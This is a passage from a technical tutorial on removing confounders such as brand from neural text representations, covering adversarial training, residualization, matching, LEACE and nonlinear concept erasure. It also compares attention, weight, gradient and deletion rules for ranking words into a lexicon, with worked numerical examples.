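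Training an encoder against this classifier rewards it for removing information about sales, which the analyst wants to keep. Training can also leave information about the confounder in the representation without affecting the adversary's accuracy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma prove that, under certain conditions, an encoder that still uses the confounder gives a linear adversary exactly the same accuracy as one that doesn't, while predicting the outcome with a wider margin. This can happen because a little information about brand can move listings further from the boundary without moving any of them across it.

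The proofs assume linear classifiers and a fixed set of underlying features, but the experiments do not. The researchers fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on three real datasets. In one, the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the confounder was the presence of negation words such as "never". Adversarial training reduced the network's reliance on negation, but much of it remained. On the other two datasets, which contained tweets and had gender and race as confounders, adversarial training made no significant difference. When the researchers started from a network that hardly relied on negation, adversarial training made it rely on negation more.

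They measured reliance with a spuriousness score:

ψ = | 1 − A / A* |

A is the network's accuracy on texts that go against the usual association, such as cheap listings that sell well and premium ones that sell badly. A* is the accuracy on the same texts of a comparison network, trained only on texts with a single value of the confounder, such as one brand, so that it can't learn to use it. If A is 60 percent and A* is 80 percent, the score is 0.25. The comparison is imperfect because a network trained on one brand has fewer examples and may not suit the other brand. Unlike an attacker's accuracy, though, the score measures the confounder's effect on predictions.

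### Three different claims

After an unsuccessful attack, an analyst needs separate evidence for each of these claims: that an attacker failed, that no attacker of a certain type can succeed, and that the prediction does not use the confounder.

To show that an attacker failed, the analyst needs its accuracy on unseen texts and some reason to think it could have succeeded. A good check is to train the same attacker on representations from an encoder trained without an adversary. If it fails there too, it may be too weak to recover the confounder.

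The choice of attacker can change the result considerably. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) attack each representation with a neural network that has five hidden layers, train it from three random starting points, and report the highest accuracy. They note that many earlier studies used only one hidden layer. They also tried other attackers on tweets from the corpus that Elazar and Goldberg used for race. On the mention dataset, a four-layer network identified race with 52.9 percent accuracy, close to the 50.1 percent for always guessing the more common label. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples, reached 57.3 percent on the same representations.

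In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) train a new two-layer network on the edited representations and report how far its accuracy is from the majority baseline. They count leakage of up to 0.5 percentage points as chance. With 2,400 test texts, however, the standard error is about one point, so a single result can't establish chance performance that precisely. They also measure how much the editing damages other information, such as a person's profession when the aim is to remove gender. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports description length alongside accuracy. Description length is the number of bits needed to encode the confounder's labels using e, and it reflects both how hard the information is to extract and how accurate the attacker becomes.

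Showing that no attacker of a given type can succeed requires a mathematical argument. For linear attackers, it is enough to show that the average of e is the same for every value of the confounder. LEACE guarantees this algebraically, but only on the data used to fit it, so a linear attacker's AUROC of exactly 0.5 on that data is no evidence about new texts. In the face photographs, He and colleagues found that a linear attacker's AUROC was exactly 0.5 on the fitting data and between 0.54 and 0.55 on new data, where a small neural network reached 0.86 to 0.90.

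Every possible attacker will fail only if e is independent of the confounder. Simai and colleagues tested for independence directly by measuring the association between e and race, then shuffling the race labels 500 times to see how strong an association chance would produce. They repeated the test on 20 separate samples of tweets from the mention dataset. The test rejected independence in none of the samples when each had 1,000 tweets, in 4 when each had 2,000, and in 13 when each had 5,000. An analyst with only 1,000 tweets would therefore have found no sign of the leakage. Simai and colleagues prove that their method removes the confounder completely under ideal conditions, but they do not claim that real training meets those conditions.

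The third claim, that the prediction does not use the confounder, concerns the outcome predictor as well as the encoder. Suppose one number in e identifies the brand, and the outcome predictor gives that number a weight of zero. An attacker will recover the brand every time, even though brand has no influence on the predicted sales. Kumar, Tan and Sharma raise this point against Elazar and Goldberg, who treated any leakage as a failure of adversarial training.

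The most direct evidence comes from a counterfactual edit, in which the analyst changes only the confounder in the text and measures how much the prediction changes. Kumar, Tan and Sharma did this with artificial sentences, where the task was to detect number words and the confounder was sentence length, which they could change freely. The results correlated at 0.83 with the spuriousness score, which supports using the score when editing is impossible.

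The edit would still be necessary even if no attacker could recover the confounder from e. In the earlier example with jokes, e could record whether a listing's humour suits its brand without revealing the brand. But if the encoder identifies the brand from its name, replacing the name in a listing changes both e and the predicted sales.

For product descriptions, the analyst can replace "Daison" with another vendor's name and run the network again. If the prediction barely changes, the network makes little use of the name, but it might still rely on Daison's house style. Editing the style is harder, because nobody has a list of the words that make it up, and a thorough rewrite might also change the description's politeness, whose effect the seller wants to know.

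### A procedure for the analyst

1. Before training the encoder, set aside texts for training the attackers, for choosing between them, and for the final test. Keep all listings of the same product in one group, so that an attacker can't succeed by recognising nearly identical descriptions.

2. Train a linear classifier, a neural network with several hidden layers and at least three random starts, and a nearest-neighbour classifier. Choose the strongest on the validation texts and report its accuracy on the test texts.

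3. Run the same attackers on an encoder trained without an adversary. Their accuracy there shows how much leakage they are able to detect.

4. Test on the natural mix of texts and on a set balanced for outcome and confounder, and give results for each outcome group separately. Divide a continuous outcome such as sales into bands. In data like Rakuten's, many vendors will have too few listings for this, so test the larger ones and state how many listings that leaves out.

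5. Replace the names of brands in the test texts and report the average change in the predicted outcome. If the outcome and confounder each have two values, report the spuriousness score as well.

6. Report the attacker's accuracy with a confidence interval, the accuracy of always guessing the most common value, the number of test texts, and the accuracy on the outcome. Repeat everything with several encoders trained from different random starts and report all the results, since choosing the best one makes leakage look smaller than it usually is.

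## Removing a confounder without an adversary

Adversarial training is hard to tune, and attackers can often recover part of the confounder afterwards. An analyst can instead residualize the outcome, match the texts, or edit the representations after training.

### Residualization

Ordinary residualization uses two regressions. The first predicts sales from the confounders, and the analyst subtracts this prediction from the actual sales. The second predicts the remainder, called the residual, from the words. In the earlier example, "luxury" makes no difference to sales within either brand, so the residuals average zero with or without the word, and the second regression gives it no weight.

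The two-step method understates the effect of a word associated with the confounder. Suppose the polite phrase appears in 90 percent of premium listings and 10 percent of cheap ones, and raises the chance of good sales by 20 percentage points within each brand. Since almost every premium listing has the phrase, the premium average already includes most of its benefit. Residuals for the premium brand average 0.02 with the phrase and −0.18 without it, and those for the cheap brand average 0.18 and −0.02. Over both brands, the averages are 0.036 and −0.036, so the second regression estimates an effect of 7.2 points instead of 20.

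The analyst can get the correct figure by residualizing the phrase too, subtracting each brand's rate of use. A single regression on the confounders and the words together also gives 20 points. For a lexicon, the underestimate helps because it lowers the rank of words that indicate the brand. But residualization still selected "nichiban" from the Rakuten health products, probably because Pryzant and colleagues controlled for the seller, while Nichiban is a manufacturer whose products many sellers could stock.

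In 2018, they combined the two regressions in a neural network called Deep Residualization:

Ŷ′ = f(C)

Ŷ = g(e, Ŷ′)

f is a small network that predicts the outcome from the confounders alone, giving Ŷ′. The encoder turns the text into e, using either of the two designs in the Adversarial Selector, and g combines e with Ŷ′ to make the final prediction, Ŷ. The error in Ŷ′ trains only f, while the error in Ŷ trains f, g and the encoder, so the encoder changes only in ways that improve the final prediction. Training uses no reversed gradient and has no λ to choose.

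Deep Residualization's objective is closer to the informativeness coefficient, I(L), than an adversary's is. I(L) compares a prediction from C with one from C and the lexicon words, and Deep Residualization makes the same two predictions with e in place of the lexicon words. An adversary would push the encoder to discard the polite phrase above because it reveals the brand, whereas Deep Residualization would encourage the encoder to keep it because the phrase improves on the prediction from brand alone.

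The match is imperfect because g receives Ŷ′ instead of the confounders. In the earlier example, jokes helped the cheap brand and hurt the premium one, and both brands' listings sold well half the time. Ŷ′ is then 0.5 for both brands, so it doesn't identify the brand. The encoder can therefore improve the final prediction by including the brand's name in e, even though the name has an I(L) of zero. Giving C to g directly would remove this benefit.

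Even then, the encoder would not be penalised for leaving the brand in e, and an attacker might recover it easily. That matters little to an analyst who wants only a word list, but anyone who needs a representation without the confounder can't use this method. Predicting outcomes for new texts also requires the confounder's value. The extra complexity doesn't always help, since both two-step residualization and a single regression on words and confounders produced better lexicons for the course descriptions.

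### Matching

Matching deals with the confounder before any training, by comparing only texts that share its value. Suppose sales are the sum of a confounder effect f(C), the effects w of the words x, and noise ε. For two listings with the same C,

Y₁ − Y₂ = w · (x₁ − x₂) + (ε₁ − ε₂)

The confounder effect cancels, whatever its shape. Residualization, by contrast, depends on the analyst fitting f well.

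Paired texts from the same author or product also share everything fixed about that author or product, including things nobody recorded. Pryzant and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Tan, Lee and Pang that compared the wording of tweets while holding topic and author fixed. The later study of click rates applied the same idea to pairs of advertisements.

Matching discards texts that have no match, and this loss rises quickly with the number of confounders. If n texts are spread evenly over K combinations of confounder values, the share with at least one match is about 1 − exp(−n/K). For the complaints, n/K is about 80, and nearly every complaint has a match. For the course descriptions, n/K is 0.044, so only about 4 percent would have one.

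Real courses cluster, so more than 4 percent would have a match. But the data cover six years, and many matches would probably be the same course in different years with almost the same description, so comparing them would reveal little about wording.

An analyst can find more matches by merging categories, such as by grouping prices into bands, but price differences within a band can still confound the comparison. Field and Tsvetkov instead matched on a single estimated probability. This works when there is one treatment, which in their case was the addressee's gender. A lexicon search has thousands of candidate words, and each would need its own probabilities and matched sample.

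### Linear concept erasure

Concept erasure edits the vectors an encoder produces and leaves the encoder unchanged. This suits an analyst who uses a large pretrained model but lacks the resources to retrain it. An early method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, removes the direction the classifier used, and repeats until linear classifiers can no longer predict it.

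Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) showed in *LEACE* that a single edit is enough. They proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every value of the confounder has the same average representation. A linear classifier's average score for a brand equals its score at the brand's average representation, so brands with the same average representation also have the same average score. Under a convex loss such as cross-entropy, variation around that average can't reduce the expected loss, so the classifier does no better than if it gave every listing the same score.

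Many edits would make the averages equal. LEACE uses the one that moves the vectors least, measured by average squared distance:

r(e) = e − W⁻¹ P W (e − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors. W rescales the vectors so they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the directions in which the brand averages differ, and W⁻¹ reverses the rescaling.

Four equally common types of listing show the difference between LEACE and simply deleting a direction.

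| Brand | Original e | First number deleted | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Premium | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Cheap | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Cheap | (−2, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |

The brand averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so they differ only in the first number. Deleting that number makes the averages equal but also removes its variation within each brand. LEACE uses the correlation between the two numbers. The first minus the second is 1 for every premium listing and −1 for every cheap one, and LEACE subtracts this difference from the first number. The average squared change is 1, compared with 2 for deletion.

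Subtracting each brand's average from its listings would give the same result in this example. This residualizes the representation instead of the outcome. It requires the attribute's value for every text, as He and colleagues note, whereas LEACE needs those values only for fitting.

Making the smallest edit doesn't always improve predictions. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove that projections that remove the same directions give the same predictions if the analyst refits a linear predictor without regularization (a penalty on large weights). In the table, both edits leave only the information in the second number. The choice of projection matters when the predictor is regularized or isn't refitted. For those cases, they propose SPLICE, which removes the same directions as LEACE but preserves the covariance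 between the representation and the outcome.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies, removing gender from the representations of the language model BERT. Accuracy at predicting a person's profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. The gap between women and men in the share of people whose profession the classifier got right fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the profession classifier raised its accuracy to 78.1 percent, but the gap rose again to 0.158. Preventing linear classifiers from predicting gender therefore did not guarantee similar error rates for women and men.

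Erasure also has a drawback for anyone who ranks words by attention. Because the weights aᵢ add up to one and LEACE only multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant,

r(Σᵢ aᵢ hᵢ) = Σᵢ aᵢ r(hᵢ)

Editing e is equivalent to editing every hidden state while leaving the attention weights unchanged. "Daison" could therefore keep the highest weight in a description even after the brand information has been removed from e. The analyst would have to rank words by their effect on the new prediction, for instance by deleting them one at a time.

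### Why a nonlinear attacker can succeed

LEACE can leave the confounder fully recoverable. In the earlier example, where a listing is premium exactly when the two numbers in e match, e averages (0, 0) for both brands. LEACE therefore changes nothing, and a network with a hidden layer can still identify the brand of every listing.

Real representations also contain such patterns. Avitan and colleagues tried to remove information about sycophancy, gender and safety from the representations of 13 language models. After LEACE, a small neural network still predicted these concepts about 19 percentage points better than always guessing the most common value.

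LEACE can also remove information about the outcome when the confounder and outcome are related. He and colleagues' variant instead makes the average representation equal across confounder groups separately within each outcome group. On their chest X-rays, it restored most of the accuracy that linear predictors of the diagnosis had lost, and it leaked close to the same amount of confounder information within diagnosis groups as LEACE. The edited representation can still reveal as much about the confounder as the outcome does.

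### Removing source and language from document vectors

Linear erasure can be enough when the analyst compares documents by the distance between their vectors. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) wanted documents on the same subject to be close together, whatever their source or language, so they fitted LEACE to the vectors from ten embedding models to erase that information.

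One test used summaries of court cases. For each summary, the researchers checked whether the nearest vector belonged to the matching summary from another source or in another language. The table gives the success rate for some of the pairings.

| Summaries | Information removed | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss, German and Italian | Language | E5-large | 0.175 | 0.826 |
| Swiss, German and French | Language | E5-large | 0.300 | 0.852 |
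| US, LexisNexis and Wikipedia | Source | E5-large | 0.209 | 0.381 |
| US, Oyez and Wikipedia | Source | E5-large | 0.489 | 0.792 |
| Swiss, German and Italian | Language | MiniLM | 0.003 | 0.023 |

Erasure can reveal similarities obscured by language differences, but MiniLM's result shows that it can't recover the meaning of Italian text if the model didn't encode it.

Another test grouped newspaper articles, summaries of congressional bills and executive orders into 21 clusters, to see whether the clusters matched 21 policy topics. For bills and newspapers, erasure raised the best model's purity (the share of documents that belong to their cluster's main topic) from 0.380 to 0.549. Erasure improved clustering for all ten models.

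Fan and colleagues checked two of the fitted erasers for damage by applying them to unrelated benchmarks for document search and sentence similarity. Performance did not fall for either of the two models they tested. That result is reassuring about general use, but an eraser fitted to the difference between bills and newspapers may have little to remove from other texts. The benchmarks also don't measure how much useful content the erasers removed from the bills and newspapers.

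The Swiss data were also a favourable case, because the language a summary is written in gives almost no information about which ruling it describes. Brand helps predict sales, so erasing it would remove more useful information.

Fan and colleagues found no improvement for English news articles from dozens of sources, many with only a handful each. Rakuten's chocolate listings, which average about 23 per vendor, could have the same problem. Fan and colleagues suggest merging similar sources into broader categories first.

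### Nonlinear erasure

To defeat nonlinear attackers, the edited representations must have the same whole distribution for every value of the confounder. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* learns a projection that brings the distributions together. It measures the distance between two brands as

average similarity of premium pairs + average similarity of cheap pairs − 2 × average similarity of mixed pairs

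With the method's similarity function, the distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The analyst chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer removes more of the confounder but also more of the other information. The method works better if LEACE removes the linear information first.

The table gives its results for gender in BERT's representations of biographies, alongside two older nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM. All figures are percentages.

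| Method | Attacker's accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| FaRM | 58.8 | 55.6 |
| KRaM | 56.4 | 51.4 |
| LEACE, then density matching, 150 dimensions | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| LEACE, then density matching, 50 dimensions | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Most common value | 53.5 | 33.5 |

Reducing gender leakage to less than one point lowered accuracy on profession by a third. Density matching did worse than the older methods when removing race from representations of tweets. With 15 dimensions, the attacker reached 57.2 percent and sentiment accuracy was 70.2 percent, compared with 53.7 and 73.9 percent for both FaRM and KRaM.

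*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) gives each group its own mapping. A classifier first predicts which group a text belongs to. The method then repeatedly rotates and rescales that group's vectors until they follow a standard bell-shaped distribution that is the same for all groups. Each mapping is reversible, so in principle only the group information is lost.

On the biographies, MUtE kept 70.2 percent accuracy on profession, while attackers' accuracy was close to that of always guessing the most common gender. The 70.2 percent can reasonably be compared with the 65.5 percent for density matching, because both studies used the same encoder and their results for FaRM and KRaM differ by only 0.2 points. On the tweets, MUtE's 71.0 percent was below FaRM's 73.3, possibly because MUtE depends on guessing the group correctly. Classifiers identify gender in the biographies 99 percent of the time but race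 in the tweets only 88 percent of the time, so a larger share of tweets goes through the wrong mapping.

Simai and colleagues train an autoencoder, a network that compresses a vector and then reconstructs it, instead of an adversary that guesses the confounder. The reconstruction step receives the confounder's true value, so the compressed vector doesn't need to contain it, and a penalty discourages the compressed vector from depending on the confounder. Deep Residualization also gives the network the confounder's contribution separately, but has no such penalty.

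When an attacker could predict gender from BERT's representations with about 56 percent accuracy, the autoencoder kept about 74 percent accuracy on profession. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) introduced the leading earlier method, Obliviator, in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. In the same comparison, Obliviator kept about 56 percent at a similar level of leakage, or 61 percent when it could use the profession labels. The proof that the autoencoder can remove the confounder and keep everything else assumes that the rest of the content is independent of the confounder. Gender and profession aren't independent, and neither are brand and sales.

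MANCE, from Avitan and colleagues, edits the vectors gradually. It trains a neural network to predict the concept and moves each vector in the direction that weakens the prediction. It moves vectors only in directions in which nearby unedited vectors vary, since other movements could produce vectors unlike those of real text. Every eight rounds, it uses a new network to detect any remaining information about the concept. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and removes the main differences in how the groups vary.

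Avitan and colleagues tested it in 119 settings, 39 of which used text. They compared methods under the same limits on how much each could damage other information. The figures below are for the text settings, with a limit of three percentage points.

| Method | Average leakage, percentage points | Settings at chance, out of 39 |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 | 5 |
| Obliviator | 4.0 | 13 |
| MANCE++ without the restriction on directions | 9.8 | 11 |
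| MANCE++ | 0.0 | 32 |

Each method's average covers only the settings where it stayed within the limit, which were 37 for MANCE++ and 30 for the version without the restriction. The paper reports 13 such settings for Obliviator in one table and 39 in another, so Obliviator's average is hard to interpret. Avitan and colleagues also used the test results to select each method's best round, which makes leakage look smaller. MANCE++'s zero is not comparable to the autoencoder's 56 percent, because the zero is an average over three concepts and 13 language models, while the 56 percent is for gender in BERT's representations alone.

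### Choosing a method

An analyst can combine these methods, for example by matching listings of the same product and then residualizing sales on price within each match.

| Situation | Method to prefer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The confounder is on record and the analyst needs only a word list | Residualization, with the confounder also given to the final predictor | The representation can still reveal the confounder |
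| Many texts share each combination of confounder values, or each product has several different descriptions | Matching | Unmatched texts go to waste |
| The encoder is fixed, and the next step is a linear predictor or a comparison of distances | Linear erasure | Nonlinear attackers may recover the confounder |
| The encoder is fixed, but the next step is a neural network | Nonlinear erasure | Accuracy on the outcome can fall sharply, and no method guarantees removal in practice |
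| The analyst can train the encoder and wants the attention weights to adapt as the confounder is removed | Adversarial training | Training is unstable and often leaves leakage |

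## Ranking words and phrases from the trained model

The trained network predicts sales from a whole description, so the analyst needs a ranking rule that scores each word. The k highest-scoring words form the lexicon. Different rules can produce quite different lexicons from the same network.

### Attention weights

In 2017, Pryzant and colleagues ranked words as follows:

1. Run the trained network on each test description and save the attention weights, aᵢ.
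2. Standardize the weights within each description. If μ is their mean and σ their standard deviation, the word at position i gets the z-score zᵢ = (aᵢ − μ) / σ.
3. If a word has several z-scores, keep the highest.
4. Select the k words with the highest scores.

The 2018 rule from Pryzant and colleagues omits the standardization and defines a word's score as the average of aᵢ over all the positions where the word appears in the test texts.

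Suppose one word in a four-word text has an attention weight of 0.70 and the other three have 0.10 each. In a ten-word text, one word has 0.28 and the other nine have 0.08 each. Attention weights in a text add up to one, so their mean over n words is 1/n. The four-word text has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √[(0.45² + 3 × 0.15²) / 4] = 0.26, so its top word's z-score is 0.45 / 0.26 = 1.73. The ten-word text has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.06, so its top word's z-score is 0.18 / 0.06 = 3.0.

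| Text | Weight of top word | z-score | Weight × text length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four words | 0.70 | 1.73 | 2.8 |
| Ten words | 0.28 | 3.0 | 2.8 |

The raw weight favours the first word and the z-score favours the second. In fact, these z-scores depend only on the length of the text. Suppose one weight is d above the mean and the other n − 1 weights are equal. Deviations from a mean add up to zero, so each of the others is d/(n − 1) below it. The variance is then

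[d² + (n − 1) × d²/(n − 1)²] / n = d²/(n − 1)

If one word in a text of n words has attention d above the mean and the other words share the rest equally, the standard deviation is d/√(n − 1). The word's z-score is d divided by this, or √(n − 1), so it doesn't depend on the size of d. In a text of 101 words, a word with 90 percent of the attention scores 10 if the rest is evenly spread, and so does a word with 1.1 percent if every other word has 0.989 percent.

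No word in a text of n words can have a z-score above √(n − 1). The chocolate descriptions on Rakuten average about 163 tokens (words or parts of words), which gives a limit of 12.7, while the limit for 1,000 tokens is 31.6. Real scores are usually lower because the other words' weights vary, but the 2017 rule still favors words from long descriptions.

Raw weights have the opposite bias, favoring words in short texts. An average word in a four-word text has a weight of 0.25, nearly as much as the top word in the ten-word text. If the texts vary a lot in length, the analyst can multiply each weight by the number of words in its text, which shows how the weight compares with an equal share of the total. Both top words then score 2.8.

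Attention weights are never negative, so neither rule shows whether a word goes with high or low sales. *Inducing Generalizable and Interpretable Lexica* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2022) distinguished positive from negative words by subtracting each word's average weight in negative reviews from its average weight in positive ones. A seller's analyst could compare best-selling with worst-selling listings in the same way, but this could bring the confounder back. If premium listings are shorter, their words get higher weights and also appear mostly among the best sellers. Calculating the difference within each brand and then averaging over brands would be safer.

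### Rare and common words

Under the 2017 rule, a word can enter the lexicon by standing out in a single description. Seven of the ten highest-scoring words for chocolate were place names, such as Kobe, Hawaii and Hiruzen.

Common words also tend to rank higher because they have more chances of a high score. If z-scores were random draws from a normal distribution, the highest of 10 would average 1.5 and the highest of 1,000 would average 3.2. The top ten for health products included "product", "order" and the polite verb ending "masu", all of which are probably common in product listings.

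Averaging removes this advantage but can hide a word that matters only in some contexts. Suppose "free" has a weight of 0.30 in 10 listings and 0.005 in another 990. Its average is 0.008, barely above the 0.006 that each token would get if a 163-token description weighted them all equally. A word that appears only once, with a weight of 0.10, would rank far higher.

Both rules therefore need a minimum word frequency. In their 2018 paper, Pryzant and colleagues limited the vocabulary to the 10,000 most common tokens in each dataset. Geng and colleagues tested the effect of word frequency by asking people whether the selected words fitted the sentiment they were meant to express. For lists based on attention, people judged that 59.7 percent of the words that appeared at least five times in the training texts fitted, compared with 11.5 percent of those that appeared once. These ratings measure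 plausibility, so they don't show which words the network relied on.

### Reading the weights of a word-count network

For the word-count form of the Adversarial Selector, the 2018 rule uses the first layer's weights, W₁, which have one column for each word. It adds up the absolute values in the word's column, a total called the l1 norm:

score(v) = Σᵢ |W₁[i, v]|

The idea is that a word needs large weights to have much influence on the representation e. But later layers can cancel or discard the first layer's output. Suppose a simple network has two hidden units, no ReLU, and a weight of 1 from each unit to the output. "Gift" has weights of 2 and −2 into the two units, and "staff" has 1 and 1. "Gift" has the higher l1 norm, 4 compared with 2, but adding it to a text changes the output by 2 − 2 = 0, while adding "staff" changes it by 2.

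Adversarial training makes this more of a problem, because the first layer could give "Daison" large weights while the second layer discards the brand. "Daison" would then rank highly even if e contained no information about the brand.

The l1 norm doesn't show the direction of a word's effect either. When Pryzant and colleagues used the same rule with Deep Residualization on the complaints, the top ten words included a full stop and a comma. They suggest that the network favoured longer and presumably more detailed complaints, but the score alone can't show whether punctuation raised or lowered the predicted chance of a timely response.

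The choice between absolute and signed weights predates these networks. Documentation on CRAN, the main archive of packages for the statistics language R, describes one function that scores inputs from 0 to 1 without indicating direction and another that sums signed products of weights. *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* tested such methods on simulated data, where the true importance of each input was known, and favoured the signed products.

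In their 2018 study of search advertisements, Pryzant and colleagues used signed products in the Directed Residualization Selector, a simplified form of Deep Residualization. Let A[v, i] be the weight from word v to the i-th number in e, and B[i, k] the weight from that number to outcome class k. The classes were high and low click rates. Each number in e provides one path from the word to the class, and the rule multiplies the two weights along each path and adds up the products:

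M_k(v) = Σᵢ A[v, i] B[i, k]

This is exactly how much the score for class k rises when word v is added to an ad. The analyst can read it from the trained weights without running the network on any text. Phrases can be scored the same way if each has its own entry in the vocabulary.

The class scores then go through a softmax, so only the differences between them affect the prediction. A word that adds 1 to the scores for both high and low click rates doesn't change it, yet ranking by M_k could put that word on both lists. With two classes, ranking by M_high − M_low avoids this. That difference is also the word's coefficient in a logistic regression that adjusts for the confounders, because the text passes through only linear layers.

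### Phrases and the outcomes they support

The Convolutional Adversarial Selector, from the same study, scores phrases using filters. Each filter has a fixed length of one to four words and produces an activation for every phrase of that length in the ad. These activations form the filter's feature map. The network averages each map to get one number in e, then uses a single linear layer to predict the click rate. A second layer predicts the brand through a gradient reversal layer.

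To score phrase j for class k, the rule multiplies its activation in each map, F[i, j], by the weight from that map to the class, W[i, k]:

M_k(j) = Σᵢ F[i, j] W[i, k]

The analyst averages each phrase's scores over the ads that contain it and selects the highest for each class.

Suppose an ad reads "shop official site now", and the network has two filters for two-word phrases. The weights from the two maps are 2 and −1 for a high click rate, and −1 and 1 for a low one.

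| Phrase | Activations | Score for high click rate | Score for low click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "shop official" | 0, 1 | −1 | 1 |
| "official site" | 3, 0 | 6 | −3 |
| "site now" | 0, 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Average | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The averages in the last row are the network's class scores for the ad. For example, both maps average 1, so the score for a high click rate is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1. The phrase scores therefore account for the whole prediction. "Official site" supports a high click rate, and the other two phrases support a low one.

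The rule comes from image recognition. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) used it to find the regions of a photograph that supported a label, such as the toothbrush in a picture of someone brushing their teeth. The paper's network was trained without object positions and located objects with an error rate of 37.1 percent, compared with 34.2 percent for an older network trained with them. The scores can therefore identify relevant parts of an image, but this doesn't show that they select useful phrases.

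A filter for two-word phrases receives only two words, so its activation, unlike the hidden state of an LSTM, can't contain information from the rest of the text. A phrase such as "official site" therefore gets the same score in every ad, and averaging its scores across ads doesn't change it. For one real estate ad, Pryzant and colleagues compared the scores from networks trained with and without gradient reversal. Without it, the scores resembled those of an ordinary regression, which gave high importance to a company's name. Gradient reversal shifted importance away from the company's name.

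Both advertising rules work only if a single linear layer connects e to the prediction. Suppose the final score were ReLU(e₁ + e₂ − 1), and a phrase raised e₁ from 0 to 1. The final score would rise by 1 if e₂ were 1, but wouldn't change if e₂ were 0. The phrase couldn't be given one fixed score, because its effect would depend on the rest of the ad.

### Gradients and deletion

Other rules can rank words from almost any network. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, measured saliency, which is based on how fast the prediction changes when a word's vector changes slightly. For a word vector xᵢ and a prediction Ŷ, the gradient is

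gᵢ = ∂Ŷ/∂xᵢ

The gradient has as many numbers as the word vector, so the analyst has to combine the gradient's numbers into one score. Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, multiply each number in the gradient by the matching number in the word vector and add up the products. If the vector is (2, 0) and the gradient is (0.5, −1), the score is 2 × 0.5 + 0 × (−1) = 1. To rank words, the analyst can average each word's scores over the texts where it appears.

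Deletion measures the effect of a word more directly:

score(v) = average of [Ŷ(T) − Ŷ(T without v)]

The average covers the texts T that contain v. If removing "staff" from a description lowers the predicted natural logarithm of sales from 3.2 to 3.0, the score for that description is 0.2, which means the network predicts about 22 percent more sales with the word than without it. The same calculation works for a phrase if the analyst deletes all its words together.

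Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, ranked words in film reviews by deleting each one and measuring how much the loss for the correct label rose, divided by the original loss. (The formula in the paper has the opposite sign from its results.) The three highest-scoring words for one network were "masterpiece", "sweetest" and "dreadful". Positive and negative words appear together because either kind can help the network find the correct label. A seller's analyst should instead use the change in predicted sales, which shows whether a word raises or lowers the prediction.

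Dividing by the original loss can also inflate scores. If deleting a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 99 to 35 percent, the loss rises from 0.010 to 1.05 and the score is about 103. If the probability falls from 60 to 5 percent, the loss rises by more, from 0.51 to 3.00, but the score is only 4.9.

Gradients and deletion can both miss words that repeat the same information. Suppose one polite phrase raises the predicted score by 1, and a second adds nothing more. If a description contains both, deleting either leaves the prediction unchanged, and the gradient for each is zero. Integrated gradients, which Ding and Koehn also tested, adds up gradients along a path from a baseline, such as an empty text, to the actual text. Here it would give each phrase 0.5.

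Gradients can also mislead when the network combines words in a complicated way. Li, Chen and colleagues trained a simple recurrent network that correctly labelled "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative. But the saliency scores emphasised the second half of the sentence, even though the network labelled that half positive when it appeared alone.

Deleting words takes longer than calculating gradients. One backward pass gives the gradients for every word in a description, but deletion requires running the network again for each word, which would mean 5.2 million runs for the 5.2 million tokens in the Rakuten chocolate data. Deletion also produces ungrammatical texts, unlike those the network trained on.

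The analyst also has to decide how much a word's frequency should count. *NormLime* (2019) combines explanations of individual predictions into an overall score for each feature, using only the explanations that involve that feature. Averaging deletion scores over the texts that contain a word similarly measures the word's effect when it appears. This average suits a seller choosing phrases to add, but the informativeness coefficient also depends on how common a word is. An analyst who wants a high coefficient should therefore rank words by p(1 − p)d², where p is the share of listings that contain the word and d is the word's effect, which the deletion score roughly estimates.

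### Leaving out the reversed gradient

After adversarial training, gradient-based scores need an extra precaution. If the analyst calculates the gradient of the total training loss, the reversal layer is still active, and each word vector receives

∂L_Y/∂xᵢ − λ ∂L_C/∂xᵢ

Suppose λ is 1. For one number in the vector for "Daison", the gradient of the sales loss is 0 and the gradient of the brand loss is 0.5. Subtracting the second from the first gives −0.5, so the name seems important even though a small change to this number would not affect the sales prediction. For one number in the vector for "recommends", both gradients are 0.3. They cancel, so the word seems to have no influence even though it affects predicted sales.

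In the advertising study, Pryzant and colleagues said this mixture of signals kept them from applying integrated gradients directly. But the signals mix only when the analyst computes the gradient from the total loss. The path from the sales prediction back to the words doesn't pass through the reversal layer, so computing the gradient from that prediction gives the signal for sales alone. This gradient still reflects adversarial training, because that training has already changed the encoder's parameters.

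Even the sales loss alone is a poor starting point. With squared error, its gradient is

∂L_Y/∂xᵢ = 2(Ŷ − Y) ∂Ŷ/∂xᵢ

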